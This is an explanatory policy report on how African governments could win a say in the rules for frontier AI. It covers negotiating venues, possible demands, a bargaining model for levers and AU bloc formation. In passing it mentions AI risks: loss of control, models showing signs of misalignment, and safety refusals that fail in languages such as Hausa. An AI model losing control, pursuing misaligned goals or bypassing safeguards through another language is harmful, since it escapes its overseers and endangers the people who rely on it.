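# How African states could bargain for influence over the rules for frontier AI

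## Who makes the rules for frontier AI, and where African states stand

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A few companies build these models, mostly in the United States and China. African states build almost none of them and have little say in the rules for testing, releasing and supervising them, although their citizens, banks and ministries bear some of the risk. Various authors have proposed that African governments bargain for a larger say by negotiating as a bloc, setting conditions on access to their markets, using minerals such as Congolese cobalt as leverage, controlling access to data and skilled workers, or passing laws that foreign developers must follow.

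No single body writes the rules for frontier AI. Companies write their own safety policies, and parliaments and regulators make law. Government institutes work out how to test models, leaders sign declarations at summits, and the G20 and the United Nations (UN) discuss common principles. The scope of the rules is also unsettled, because the frontier moves whenever a developer releases a better model and governments often use the word "frontier" without defining it. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), signed by Norway, Finland and others, does not define it. A negotiator would have to agree early which models a rule covers.

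### Africa's share of the industry

Africa has about 1.5 billion people, nearly a fifth of the world's population. But frontier AI developers are basically in two countries, the United States and China, according to Rein Tammsaar, the Estonian ambassador who co-chaired the UN's AI talks in Geneva (allAfrica, *Global Push for AI Governance Amid Warnings of 'Catastrophic Harm'*, 2026). That leaves Africa with little or no share of frontier model development.

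Broader measures show a similar pattern. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) reports that China holds 69.7% of AI patents and the United States 14.2%, which leaves about 16% for all other countries. *Priorities for Africa* (Tombe and Kilungu, 2026) puts the continent's share of data centres at 2%. Neither figure directly measures the ability to train a frontier model, because patents are legal filings and one campus built for AI training can hold more computing power than many ordinary server halls. But the cost of catching up is high and rising. Okolo and Raji cite a forecast that training a prominent model will cost $1 billion by 2027.

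The International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, reported in 2024 that 37% of people in Africa used the internet, against 67% worldwide. Africa's market for AI is therefore currently smaller than its population suggests, which matters to any government that hopes to use market access as a bargaining tool.

### Companies and national governments

The first rules for a frontier model come from its developer. A company's safety policy typically lists the dangerous abilities the company will test for, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and the precautions it will take if it finds them. The company decides what the policy says and can change it later, and no government, African or otherwise, has a vote. Okolo and Raji argue that firms such as Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Baidu set the standards in practice, because they control the infrastructure and lead the research.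 The US government has not taken that role away from them. In September 2026 President Donald Trump brought together several top executives, who signed an agreement mainly on self-regulation, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026).

An African government can still approach a developer directly, as Kenya did in September 2026 when it signed a joint declaration with the US company Anthropic. *Kenya Signs Responsible AI Declaration With Anthropic* (Whitehead, 2026) describes a framework for cooperation on responsible AI, research and applications, signed days after the company had named Kenya in a threat report. Such a framework gives Kenya a way to communicate with the company, but a say over its safety policy would be a much larger concession.

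National law can compel a company, unlike the company's own promises. *Understanding the AI Governance Dialogue and what it means for Africans*, by the policy research organisation Research ICT Africa, describes how the three largest powers approach AI regulation differently. The EU's AI Act grades obligations by risk and stresses rights, the United States relies on sector-specific guidelines and self-regulation, and China builds AI into state planning. Legislators and officials in Brussels, Washington and Beijing make these decisions, and African states have no formal role in them.

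Rules made elsewhere still affect African states. The EU can enforce its AI Act against foreign developers, and the Act may also spread through what the legal scholar Anu Bradford calls the Brussels effect, in which companies find it cheaper to follow EU rules everywhere than to leave the EU market or run separate versions. *Towards a Fourth Digital Empire?* (Spiniello, 2026) develops Bradford's wider point that legal influence spreads through material relationships. European law reaches foreign firms because they want access to the European market, while American platforms and Chinese-financed networks carry their own countries' choices abroad. Critics cited by Okolo and Raji doubt that rules written for Europe suit countries with different economies and weaker enforcement.

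### Testing institutes and summits

Rules about dangerous AI abilities depend on good tests for those abilities, and a small group of governments works on the tests together. They founded the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in 2024 and have since renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. Kenya is the only African member, and it has no duty to represent its neighbours.

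The network's members compare ways of evaluating models, and at their meeting in Seoul in July 2026 they completed their first guidance on best practice. The network makes no law, but Kenya's membership could still prove one of the more useful positions an African state holds. Once many regulators use the same test, it becomes hard to replace, and Kenya is present while the members are still arguing over methods.

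Summits are more visible and less technical. The host usually decides whom to invite and circulates the first draft, and leaders then choose whether to sign. France's Paris Call of November 9, 2026 began with six governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists no African government among these first signers. The signers promised a common framework for evaluating frontier models, publication of non-sensitive test results, and independent outside evaluation. They also gave the network of institutes a part in making test results comparable and accessible across regions, which makes Kenya's membership somewhat more valuable.

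African leaders had a larger part in the Norwegian and Finnish call two months earlier. Presidents William Ruto of Kenya and Cyril Ramaphosa of South Africa signed it alongside the leaders of Germany, Canada, Singapore and others. The signers asked companies for mandatory testing before release, and asked governments to share reports of serious incidents and ensure that countries in all regions have access to expertise and trusted evaluation. Most ambitiously, they asked UN members to explore a new international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross certain capability thresholds. By November 20, 32 states and the European Commission had signed, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026).

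The two declarations have no legal force. The United States and China were not among the first signers of either one, which is a serious gap because frontier AI developers are based there.

### The African Union, the G20 and the UN

The African Union (AU) has 55 member states and its headquarters in Addis Ababa. Heads of state meet in its Assembly, ministers meet in its Executive Council, and a Commission does the daily work. The AU has no general power to negotiate about AI on its members' behalf.

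The African Union does have a common text, the *Continental AI Strategy* (2024), which its Executive Council adopted in Accra on July 18 and 19, 2024. Member states are to carry it out between 2025 and 2030. Its five areas of work are spreading the benefits of AI, building capability, reducing risk, working with industry, and regional and international cooperation. On its page about the Strategy, the African Union asks members for unified national approaches and says it wants stronger global cooperation and a leading position for Africa in inclusive and responsible AI. Okolo and Raji add that the Strategy accepts the need to meet international best practice. They class it as guidance that could prepare the way for a binding regional instrument but does not itself bind members in negotiations.

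The risks covered in the Strategy also overlap only partly with those in the frontier safety debate. Okolo and Raji describe four groups of risk in the Strategy: environmental damage, system-level problems such as bias and poor data protection, structural effects such as unemployment and unequal access, and threats to African values, which include disinformation and the loss of indigenous knowledge. The Paris signers focused on cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse, and loss of control over AI. An African delegation that brings the Strategy to negotiations may find that the other side regards much of it as a different subject.

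The AU has been a full member of the G20, the forum of large economies, since 2023, and South Africa is the only African country with its own seat. Members work by consensus, so in principle any of them can hold up a text. But the result is a political promise, and each year's presidency has wide control over the agenda and the guest list. Even full membership is less secure than it looks. In November 2025 Trump announced that he would not invite South Africa to the 2026 summit in Miami.

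African states have their greatest advantage in numbers at the UN, where they hold 54 of the 193 seats in the General Assembly. In August 2025 the Assembly set up two bodies for AI, a scientific panel and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel has 40 experts, who do not represent governments, and eight of them are African by Tombe and Kilungu's count. The Dialogue is open to every member state. Estonia and El Salvador chaired its first session, in Geneva on July 6 and 7, 2026. Secretary-General António Guterres later said that 111 of the participating countries had never joined a discussion on AI before, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026).

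The Dialogue cannot make binding decisions. Research ICT Africa compared it to the Internet Governance Forum, an older UN meeting that shapes agendas and expectations without legislating. The organisation thought African delegations could gain influence there if they coordinated their position and insisted on the AU's framework as a reference point. Otherwise, it expected them to keep negotiating individually with the dominant regulatory blocs. It also warned that UNESCO, the OECD (a club of mostly rich economies) and the International Telecommunication Union run AI initiatives with overlapping mandates, which favours stronger states because a government that dislikes how discussions are going in one forum can move to another.

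### Talks open in late 2026

Two processes are at an early enough stage for African governments to shape the text. Guterres opened the first on November 23, at an AI safety summit in Bridgetown, Barbados. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he called on member states to develop, within a year, a multilateral framework for managing AI risk and to back it with independent oversight. The framework would include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements, independent evaluation of advanced models, and support to help every country put these into practice. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that he told the Security Council a day later that states should agree on common baselines for frontier systems and that companies must be accountable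 too.

Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technology, told Global Issues that the proposal is neither a treaty nor regulation, and that countries could use it to build their own safety arrangements. Even if it fully succeeds, the framework would not bind any developer until a government wrote it into law. Guterres leaves office at the end of December 2026, so a successor will inherit the deadline. The promise of practical support may be the most valuable part of the proposal for African states. According to World Bank figures Gill cited, high-income countries have 500 teams for responding to cyber incidents and low-income countries have six. Participants in Bridgetown also proposed regional pools of shared AI chips to give countries a basic level of computing power.

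The second process is British. Prime Minister Andy Burnham said on November 30 that the United Kingdom would use its G20 presidency in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) gives four principles for it:

- AI does what people want, and people can tell when it goes wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents.
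- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Britain's AI Security Institute is due to publish details of proposed international standards before the Miami meeting. The AU will have a member's seat when the G20 considers the compact, and Kenya already works with the British institute through the testing network.

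Alongside these two, the Paris and the Norwegian and Finnish declarations remain open for signature, and the Global Dialogue meets again in New York in 2027.

### What a seat is worth

Those who think African states should press hard for a place now base their case on timing. Tammsaar said developing countries fear that AI is moving so fast that they may never catch up. Okolo and Raji see the same danger in rule-making, because the countries with the most resources entrench their hold over governance as their technical lead grows. They point to data protection, where the EU's regulation became the model for much of the world, and want wide inclusion in AI governance so that this does not happen again. Spiniello sees value in a document like the AU's Strategy because it lets states coordinate their priorities before the final stages of negotiations, when little can be changed.

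The opposing view is that formal participation may bring little influence. Spiniello concedes much of this, describing participation as formally broad while control over infrastructure, agendas and concepts stays concentrated. Tombe and Kilungu support global governance of AI but call it insufficient, because people suffer the harms locally and weak national institutions cannot enforce what diplomats agree. On this view, a government might do better to have its few specialists build a working regulator at home than attend more conferences.

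The second view fits the present venues better. African states have the most seats at the UN, which cannot bind developers, but none in the legislatures and company boardrooms that can. The argument from timing still holds for technical standards and first drafts, where taking part early is much easier than making corrections later. It is weaker for declarations, because any leader can sign them and companies can disregard them.

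Two speakers at Bridgetown proposed setting conditions on the sale of AI. In a video message, President Emmanuel Macron of France argued that companies should have to accept the Paris principles to gain access to markets. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, wanted the power to shut off a frontier model in an emergency and said it "has to be a condition of the sale", allAfrica reports. Both proposals depend on the buyer being able to refuse. France can threaten to refuse through the EU's single market, but Barbados has fewer than 300,000 people, so a developer would lose very little by leaving.

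## Choosing a demand and testing whether a lever can win it

A small country can still win a concession if its demand is easy enough to meet. A developer that would lose little by leaving the Barbados market might agree to tell the country's government about serious incidents, because reporting them takes little effort, but it would not slow its research to keep the same customers. A negotiator therefore has to choose the demand together with the lever, meaning the thing a state can grant or withhold to obtain a concession. The state that makes the demand is the sender, and the company or government that receives it is the target.

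### Six demands and their cost

African governments could ask for at least six things, which differ widely in cost and need the consent of different parties.

| Demand | Who can grant it | What it costs the target |
|---|---|---|
| A seat in talks | Summit hosts, the G20 presidency, UN members, the network of testing institutes | Some control over the agenda |
| Notice of serious incidents | Developers, or their home governments by law | Staff time, embarrassment, possible lawsuits |
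| Safety tests in African languages | Developers and government testing institutes | Testers, early access to models, sometimes a later release |
| Guaranteed access to models | Developers and cloud companies, if their home government allows it | Computing power that could serve other customers |
| A share of revenue | Developers by contract, or African governments through taxes | The sum itself, every year |
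| Binding limits on development | Lawmakers in the developer's home country, or several governments by treaty | Delay, and perhaps a lead over rivals |

Hosts give up little by offering a seat in talks, mainly because a seat by itself changes little. The concession is small enough that Abungu, Malonza and Adan (2023), in *Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome?*, advise hosts to make it without being asked. They expect countries that have to fight for a voice to grow suspicious and give weak support to whatever the talks produce.

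Incident notices are probably a better demand for a small state to make. A developer that already sends reports to one government needs only to add a recipient, although it may worry about leaks. African lawmakers can also build on existing cybersecurity laws, such as Kenya's, which Abungu and colleagues point out already impose similar reporting duties on fairly small organisations.

The case for language tests is partly technical. *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* (Iluobe and Selvan, 2026) cites research by Ireri and colleagues which found that safety evaluations designed elsewhere do not transfer reliably to African settings, in part because of the number of languages. A model might refuse a dangerous request in English but answer it in Hausa. The developer would also want to know about such failures, so the net cost of agreeing to the tests is lower than the bill for testers.

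Guaranteed access is hard to secure. Leicht, who writes about AI policy for mid-sized powers, identifies three dangers for a country that imports its AI: the supplier may raise prices or offer a weaker model, ration computing power when capacity is short, or cut the country off altogether. Being able to switch suppliers protects against high prices. Buying from data centres in several places helps against rationing, which matters because a buyer cannot stockpile AI. But Leicht sees no complete protection against a cut-off. A company can also keep a promise of access only if its government allows it. When the US government blocked access to Anthropic's Fable model, the main reaction abroad was alarm that Washington held a "kill switch", according to *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, a memo from Stanford's Program on Geopolitics, Technology, and Governance that followed a June 2026 workshop.

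A share of revenue is the easiest demand to price, because the target loses what the sender gains, but it does not change the rules for frontier AI.

Binding limits on development would require the largest concession. They could include compulsory pauses when a model in training shows both significant abilities and signs of misalignment. Abungu and colleagues suggest such pauses as a condition for using government supercomputers. An African state could impose that condition only on machines in its own territory, and Abungu and colleagues accept that American regulation is probably the main way to control the leading companies.

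Some of these demands also conflict, because a government that bargains hard for access could end up with less say over the rules. Chatham House, the London policy institute, describes how the United Arab Emirates used its capital, energy and geopolitical position to obtain American models and investment in data centres. It warns that countries that tie themselves to a superpower in this way may have to adopt the superpower's standards and regulations.

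### What African governments ask for now

The closest evidence on African governments' priorities comes from Iluobe and Selvan's study of how these governments talk about AI in public. They collected 35 speeches, press releases and statements issued from 2023 to 2026 by the African Union (AU) and ten governments: Nigeria, South Africa, Kenya, Ghana, Rwanda, Ethiopia, Zambia, Côte d'Ivoire, Morocco and Uganda. They added the AU's strategy and national strategies or policy frameworks from thirteen countries (they give the number as twelve in their introduction).

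The researchers read each document in full and coded it by hand because the collection was too small and varied for statistical text analysis. They rated each strategy on its tone (enthusiastic, instrumental or cautious), its emphasis on development, its attention to safety, and its depth (how fully it specifies institutions, monitoring and enforcement). They sorted the speakers into three groups. "Development Champions" present AI mainly as a source of growth, "Governance Advocates" stress ethics and regulation, and "Strategic Balancers" combine large ambitions with serious discussion of risk.

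All fourteen strategies rated high on development. Only Nigeria's and Morocco's rated high on safety, while those of Côte d'Ivoire, Senegal, Egypt, Zambia, Benin and Mauritania rated low. Judged by their speeches, South Africa, Kenya, Morocco and the AU were Governance Advocates, and Ethiopia, Zambia, Côte d'Ivoire and Uganda were Development Champions. What leaders say can differ from what their officials write. Ethiopia's strategy rated medium to high on safety but its speeches rated low, and its prime minister, Abiy Ahmed, has said, "Our slumber worries me more than AI."

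Governments that discussed risk focused mostly on disinformation, privacy, bias, cybersecurity and lost jobs. Iluobe and Selvan found much less about dangers they call structural, such as the concentration of power in a few companies or states, dependence on foreign technology, and advanced systems that pursue harmful goals. Kenya's strategy is a partial exception because it names data colonialism and the power of platforms as problems.

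These ratings measure what governments emphasized, not what they demanded from foreign developers or did afterwards, and governments often promise more in their strategies than their ministries can deliver. All the statements come from occasions devoted to AI, and the study left out some material because of language. With about three statements per speaker, one summit speech could change a rating, and Iluobe and Selvan report no check on whether a second reader would have coded the documents the same way. They also chose from the continent's most active governments on AI, and they expect the others to pay even less attention to safety.

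The pattern is still useful to a negotiator. Every government studied would support a demand for access or investment. If these governments demanded binding limits, the other side would notice that they rarely mention the dangers those limits address. Incident notices and language tests are probably easier to agree on, because they address both the worries about disinformation and cybercrime that African governments already express and the concerns of the frontier safety debate. Kenya and South Africa, both Governance Advocates, have gone somewhat further by backing mandatory testing in the Norwegian and Finnish call.

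### How a target decides

A target that refuses a demand is taking a gamble, because the sender may carry out its threat or may back down. Let q be the chance that the sender carries it out, as the target judges it. Let L be the target's loss if that happens, and K the cost of conceding. A target that cares only about its expected losses concedes when

q × L > K

Suppose a government threatens to exclude a developer from its market. Using invented figures, exclusion would cost the developer $200 million and conceding would cost $50 million. The developer should concede only if q, the probability that the government carries out its threat, is greater than 50/200, or 25%.

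By the same arithmetic, a lever cannot win a concession that costs the target more than L, even if the target is certain that the threat will be carried out. If the government asks for a pause in training that would cost the developer $1 billion, it will fail however determined it is, because the developer would rather lose $200 million.

K can also be larger than it looks. If five other governments would make the same demand once the developer agreed to the first, its bill would be $300 million instead of $50 million, and refusing would be cheaper. The costs of incident notices mostly do not add up as payments do, because a company can use one reporting system for many governments.

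The target must also believe that conceding will end the matter. If it sees a 10% chance that the government will exclude it even if it concedes, conceding reduces its risk only from q to 10%. The condition becomes (q − 10%) × L > K, so in the example q must exceed 35%. A government with a reputation for reopening agreements therefore has to make a stronger threat to win the same thing.

#### What determines the target's loss

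The economist Albert Hirschman gave the classic account of L in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945), which examined how unequal trade creates political power. Eichengreen describes its "influence effect", in which a dominant state arranges its trade so that a disruption would hurt its partners more than itself. Similarly, if a country buys all its AI from one company but accounts for only 1% of that company's sales, a disruption would hurt the country more than the company.

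L is the loss that remains after the target has adapted as well as it can. If a buyer would lose $200 million by going without a material but could get it elsewhere for an extra $20 million, L is $20 million. The buyer's outside option, meaning what it can do if there is no agreement, reduces the sender's power by nine-tenths.

Dependence alone is not enough for political influence. *Economic interdependence, bargaining power, and political influence* (1988) uses bargaining theory to show that two sides will trade economic resources for a political concession only if both end up better off than if they had bargained over the economic gains alone. If a government could extract at most $40 million a year in tax from a foreign company and already collects all of it, the company has no reason to accept a further duty that costs it $5 million. The government would have to lower the tax to $35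 million, and should do so only if it values the new duty at more than $5 million. On this reasoning, a state that already gets the best price it can for an asset must give up some of that money to win a political concession.

Hirschman also returned critically to his own book in *Beyond asymmetry* (1978), and according to the 1988 article, he gave reasons to think the effect was weaker than he had first implied.

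#### Why threats lose credibility

The economist Thomas Schelling wrote about q in the setting of war. In *The Diplomacy of Violence*, he argued that the power to hurt works best when a state holds it in reserve, because the prospect of damage makes the other side give way. Whether anyone believes the threat depends partly on how much the other side can hurt the state in return. In *The Art of Commitment*, he added that states sometimes bluff, and sometimes threaten sincerely but change their minds when the time comes to act.

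A developer may doubt that a government will carry out a threat that would also hurt the government itself. Excluding a developer might cost a government $20 million in lost services, jobs and investment. The government will go ahead only if following through is worth more than that, perhaps because it protects the government's reputation in later disputes or pleases voters. The developer cannot see how much the government values these benefits. If it thinks any figure between zero and $100 million is equally likely, it will put the chance of exclusion at 80%. Its expected loss is then 80% of $200 million, or $160 million, so it should concede the $50 million.

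If exclusion would cost the government $80 million, it would still cost the developer $200 million, but the developer puts the chance of it happening at only 20%. The developer's expected loss therefore falls to $40 million, and it should refuse the demand. The threat stops working once exclusion would cost the government $75 million or more.

So comparing how much a threat would hurt each side can mislead. Slantchev (2014), in *National Security Strategy*, shows that a threat can be credible even if it would hurt the sender more than the target. On the assumptions above, a threat that would cost the government $70 million and the developer $60 million has a 30% chance of being real. The developer's expected loss is therefore $18 million, which is enough to win a concession that would cost it $15 million.

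Slantchev lists three ways to make a commitment more credible: reducing one's own freedom of action, changing future payoffs, and manipulating risk. An African parliament could reduce the government's freedom of action by passing a law that automatically suspends a company's licence if it misses a deadline, so that no minister has to decide under pressure. A government could change its payoffs by arranging a replacement service in advance, or by publicly promising voters that it will not give in. These steps are risky because a government that has bound itself will suffer the loss if the developer refuses anyway.

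#### Who controls the asset

A government does not necessarily control a valuable asset inside its country's borders. In *Weaponized Interdependence*, Farrell and Newman (2019) studied economic networks in which a few hubs have far more connections than the rest. States with authority over a hub can use it to gather information (the "panopticon effect") or to cut others off (the "chokepoint effect"). To do either, a state also needs domestic institutions that can give orders to the hub's operators.

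Farrell and Newman compare two networks to show why institutions matter. In the messaging system that banks use for international transfers, the United States and its allies have both the authority and the institutions to exclude a country if they agree to. On the internet, the United States can require hub companies to hand over information but has no domestic institutions to make them shut out another state. An African government may likewise have an important mine or data centre on its territory but lack the contracts, inspectors or border controls to stop its output from leaving.

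Most African states supply materials and labour to the AI industry and buy services from it, but do not sit at one of its hubs. They are therefore more like Hirschman's trading partners than like the United States in Farrell and Newman's account. Their position depends heavily on how easily the other side can replace them.

### Five questions for any lever

These arguments lead to five questions that a negotiator can ask about any proposed lever:

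- Does the target need the asset? If it can do without, L is close to zero.
- Can it find a substitute? Other suppliers, stockpiles and new technology all reduce L, and they usually reduce it further the longer a dispute lasts.
- Does the sender control the asset? If smugglers, foreign owners or a neighbouring state can keep supplying it, both q and L fall.
- Can the sender bear the cost of withholding it? If its budget or its citizens would suffer badly, the target will expect it to back down, and q falls.
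- Can the asset be tied to a demand about AI rules? The party that needs it must be able to grant the demand or to put pressure on someone who can, and the sender must be willing to give up what else the asset could buy.

A plan fails if the answer to any one question is clearly "no", however strong the other answers are. A target that desperately needs a material will still ignore a threat from a government that cannot stop its export. Many plans that sound good at first fail the question about AI rules. For example, a battery maker may badly need a country's minerals but have no say in how OpenAI tests its models.

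### The case that countries without frontier developers have influence

In a 2023 paper, Abungu and colleagues dispute the assumption that countries of the global south can play only a marginal part in preventing an AI catastrophe. They make four claims and take most of their evidence from India and Singapore.

Abungu and colleagues first claim that some of these countries could host the training of highly capable AI. India had built 18 supercomputers by then, and its best, AIRAWAT, ranked 75th in the world. For Africa, they cite Amazon's and Microsoft's data centres in South Africa. They took 10 megawatts as the minimum power for a site that could train the most capable models, and noted that a 10-megawatt solar farm served Amazon's South African centre. That threshold is now far out of date, since Leicht measures new American computing clusters in gigawatts, or thousands of megawatts. Developers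 can also train elsewhere, and Abungu and colleagues acknowledge that developers have tended to prefer sites near home.

Abungu and colleagues also point to the workers who compare and label a model's answers so that its developer can train it to behave better. Kenyans have done this work for OpenAI through the contractor Sama. The paper suggests that governments could raise wages and taxes in the industry to make dangerous models more expensive to build, but accepts that rich developers might simply pay. The argument depends on how much developers still need African workers for this work.

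A country could also matter because of what its developers might do with open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Abungu and colleagues describe a technique that cut the memory needed to adapt a large model from more than 780 gigabytes to 48, which fits on a single chip. A skilled team in almost any country might therefore turn an open model into a dangerous one, and the researchers propose that governments require risk assessments and, in serious cases, approval before release. They rate India and Singapore as capable of producing such models. In the 2023 index they use, Singapore ranked third for AI capacity, South Africa 55th, Nigeria 60th and Kenya last at 62nd.

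The danger of a loophole gives other governments a reason to want African cooperation. But an African government that threatened to tolerate dangerous models would put its own citizens at risk and weaken its case for a place in safety talks. It could more plausibly offer to enforce international rules in return for money, training and a role in writing them.

The remaining claim is about diplomacy, and the African evidence for it is much better. TRIPS, the World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property, required members to protect patents, including those on medicines, for at least 20 years. During the HIV epidemic, South Africa led developing countries in arguing that public health should come before patents. In June 2001 the African Group at the WTO, with Brazil, India and others, asked for a special discussion of the conflict. That November in Doha, WTO members confirmed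 that governments could license other firms to make a patented medicine without the patent owner's consent. A further decision in August 2003 let countries without adequate drug factories import cheaper versions made under such licenses.

The medicines campaign is a precedent for changing a global rule from a weak economic position. But its leaders asked for freedom to act at home under a treaty that everyone had already signed. Binding limits on frontier AI would require the United States and China to accept new duties, which is a much bigger concession. A closer equivalent to what the campaign sought would be an international declaration that any country may demand test results, or refuse a model, without facing trade retaliation.

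Abungu and colleagues also warned that diplomatic influence could make AI less safe. If governments came to see highly capable AI as essential to development, they might support weaker international rules and relax their own privacy and labour laws to attract developers. Iluobe and Selvan's ratings suggest that African governments have largely adopted that view, although the ratings do not show that any government has weakened its laws as a result.

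A second paper, *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI* (Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues, 2024), urges everyone concerned for these countries to use the levers they have. It gives strong reasons to want influence, including the risks of worse armed conflict, more durable authoritarian rule and loss of demand for low-cost labour. Its definition of the global south excludes Singapore, one of the two main examples in the 2023 paper. The argument about labour implies that some levers will weaken as AI improves, because a country gains no bargaining power by withholding work that nobody needs any more.

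Stanford's Program on Geopolitics, Technology, and Governance lists three possible sources of leverage that countries can offer or withhold: scarce resources such as minerals or cheap energy, a market too large for AI companies to ignore, and valuable local data. Its examples are India's data and Brazil's energy. It suggests that the United States could guarantee access to frontier models in return for commitments on safety and security. It calls the leverage of states without such assets "unclear".

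The Program also cautions that a country may be able to use its leverage only once, because suppliers and customers will then look for alternatives. In the terms used above, the first threat lowers L for every later one. A government with such a lever should prefer a concession that will outlast it, such as a permanent place in a testing network or a duty written into the law of the developer's home country. An annual payment is less secure because the company can stop paying once it finds another supplier.

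Leicht argues that mid-sized powers should bargain as buyers, because they cannot build frontier models and would waste time and money trying. They should negotiate long-term agreements in which they host or finance computing power and receive guaranteed access to models for their governments and businesses. Exporters have a reason to offer decent terms, because a buyer facing intolerable ones may turn to its own inferior systems, and the exporter would lose the sale.

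The argument fits African states less well than the larger economies Leicht has in mind. A developer loses little when a small customer leaves, and a government that badly wants frontier AI for growth will struggle to convince anyone that it would refuse the technology. Open-weight models help a little, because a ministry that can run its services on one loses less by excluding a foreign supplier, which makes its threat more believable. But Leicht thinks these models are usually a generation behind the frontier and doubts that developers will keep releasing good ones. He also advises importers to negotiate jointly. The Stanford program agrees that pooling could matter, but says whether countries can combine their leverage by region still needs research.

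## Forming a bloc that can negotiate

A developer could more easily accept losing one African market than losing twenty. To pool their markets, governments have to agree on a demand and on who will present it, then stay together when the other side offers some of them a separate deal. African Union (AU) members often reach such agreements by adopting a common position, a negotiating stance they formally agree to defend together. Staying together is harder because the AU has few ways to enforce its members' commitments.

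### Who drafts, adopts and presents a common position

The procedure is most developed in climate talks. *Implementing the Paris Agreement in Africa*, from the UN Economic Commission for Africa (UNECA), describes the African Group of Negotiators, which brings together technical negotiators from every African country and is chaired by one country for two years at a time. UNECA has hosted a yearly workshop where government representatives agree on positions for each strand of the talks. The negotiators report to a conference of environment ministers and ultimately to a committee of heads of state, according to MyJoyOnline's *AGN chair emphasises importance of Africa's unity in global negotiations*. So officials draft the text, politicians authorise it, and the chair speaks for the group in the talks.

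African governments took more than two decades to build a bloc that could negotiate on climate change. Their environment ministers' conference dates from 1985, and *Africa's Approach to Climate Change Negotiation* identifies the likely turning point as 2009, when leaders endorsed a committee of heads of state.

The AU is still drafting a common position on AI. In April 2026 its Peace and Security Council, a body of 15 member states that deals mainly with conflict, asked the AU Commission to speed up work on the position, which covers AI and its effects on peace, security, democracy and development. The Commission works with an advisory group chaired by Samson Itodo and is to submit the text to the Council. The African Union Peace and Security Council's *Communiqué* (2026) contains no deadline and no plan for submitting the text to the Assembly of heads of state. At that point AU members had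 the Continental AI Strategy but no agreed list of demands to put to a developer.

The Council called for AI systems in African languages, which is consistent with a demand that is easy to meet, such as language tests. It also favoured policies that support keeping data on the continent, transferring technology and disclosing source code. A developer would probably consider its code one of its most valuable secrets, so a bloc would need a very large combined market to get it.

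It is also unclear who would negotiate for the bloc. In February 2026 the Assembly made Ethiopia's prime minister, Abiy Ahmed, the AU's champion for AI and digital health. But the AU and South Africa have separate seats in the G20, and Kenya is the only African member of the international network of testing institutes. Abiy has also said little about safety in his public speeches, so he may be more convincing on investment than on limits to AI development.

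A government that dislikes a common position can enter a formal reservation. The African Union's *Assembly Decisions* (2026) records one that Morocco entered in February 2026 to a decision on reparations and relations with the Caribbean. A government that accepts a common position and later acts against it also risks little. The AU's founding treaty allows sanctions against members that ignore its decisions, but the AU has mostly penalised governments that took power in coups or fell behind on their dues.

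Even a bloc's spokesman can depart from its agreed position. Meles Zenawi, then Ethiopia's prime minister, represented Africa at the Copenhagen climate summit in 2009. After talks with the French president, Nicolas Sarkozy, he offered to scale back African expectations on funding in return for more reliable money. African campaigners accused him of selling out the continent, but he remained its leading voice on climate.

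### Why the AU cannot sign trade terms for its members

Wamkele Mene, who heads the secretariat of the African Continental Free Trade Area (AfCFTA), said in Davos in January 2026 that African countries should negotiate trade collectively but "we do not yet have the legal authority to do so", according to ENA's *AfCFTA Chief Urges Africa to Build Own Market as Global Trade Fragments* (2026). He contrasted the African Union with the European Union and complained that separate talks with the United States were weakening Africa's bargaining power.

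Gerhard Erasmus, a founder of the South African trade law centre tralac, explains that an international organisation can make only the treaties its own rules allow. EU members have authorised the European Commission to negotiate trade agreements for them. AU members have asked their organisation to promote and defend common positions, but have kept control of trade policy. Tralac argues that giving up such a power is so large a step that it needs clear words in a treaty and should not be assumed.

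The AU can still draft a treaty, but each member government decides whether to ratify it. Its convention on cybersecurity and personal data, adopted in 2014, did not get the 15 ratifications it needed until 2023. Frontier AI would change greatly during a delay that long.

The AU's lack of authority to bind its members makes its threats and promises less credible. If it threatened to shut a developer out of Africa, 55 governments would each have to carry out the threat under their own laws, and the developer would doubt that they all would. If it promised access in return for a concession, it could not stop a member from adding further conditions a month later.

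The AfCFTA does not fill the gap, although 50 countries have ratified it. It is a free trade area, so its members lower the barriers between themselves but each keeps its own trade policy towards outsiders. Members of a customs union charge a common tariff on imports from outside and decide jointly how to deal with other countries. tralac's *African Responses to Global Crises*, written before the agreement took effect in 2019, points out that the AfCFTA's institutions have no power to overrule governments and no explicit mandate to deal with third parties. The agreement mentions a continental customs union only as something to prepare for "at a later stage", with no date. Its protocol on goods even allows members to make preferential deals with outsiders, under certain conditions.

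According to tralac, a customs union would also have to harmonise rules on services. Most African customers get frontier AI as a service, so the union's members would need common rules for AI services as well as a common tariff.

Boamah (2026) makes a more modest proposal, under which the AfCFTA secretariat would take part in members' outside trade negotiations and a team of AU experts would review the agreements members have already signed. This would transfer no power to the AU, but it could let each government learn what a foreign partner had offered its neighbours, which would make quiet side deals harder.

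### The 2001 campaign on medicines

African governments had none of these powers when they led the 2001 campaign over drug patents and the WTO's TRIPS agreement. Odell (2006), in *Reframing the issue*, calls the result puzzling because a coalition "lacking obvious power" made large gains against powerful companies and their home governments.

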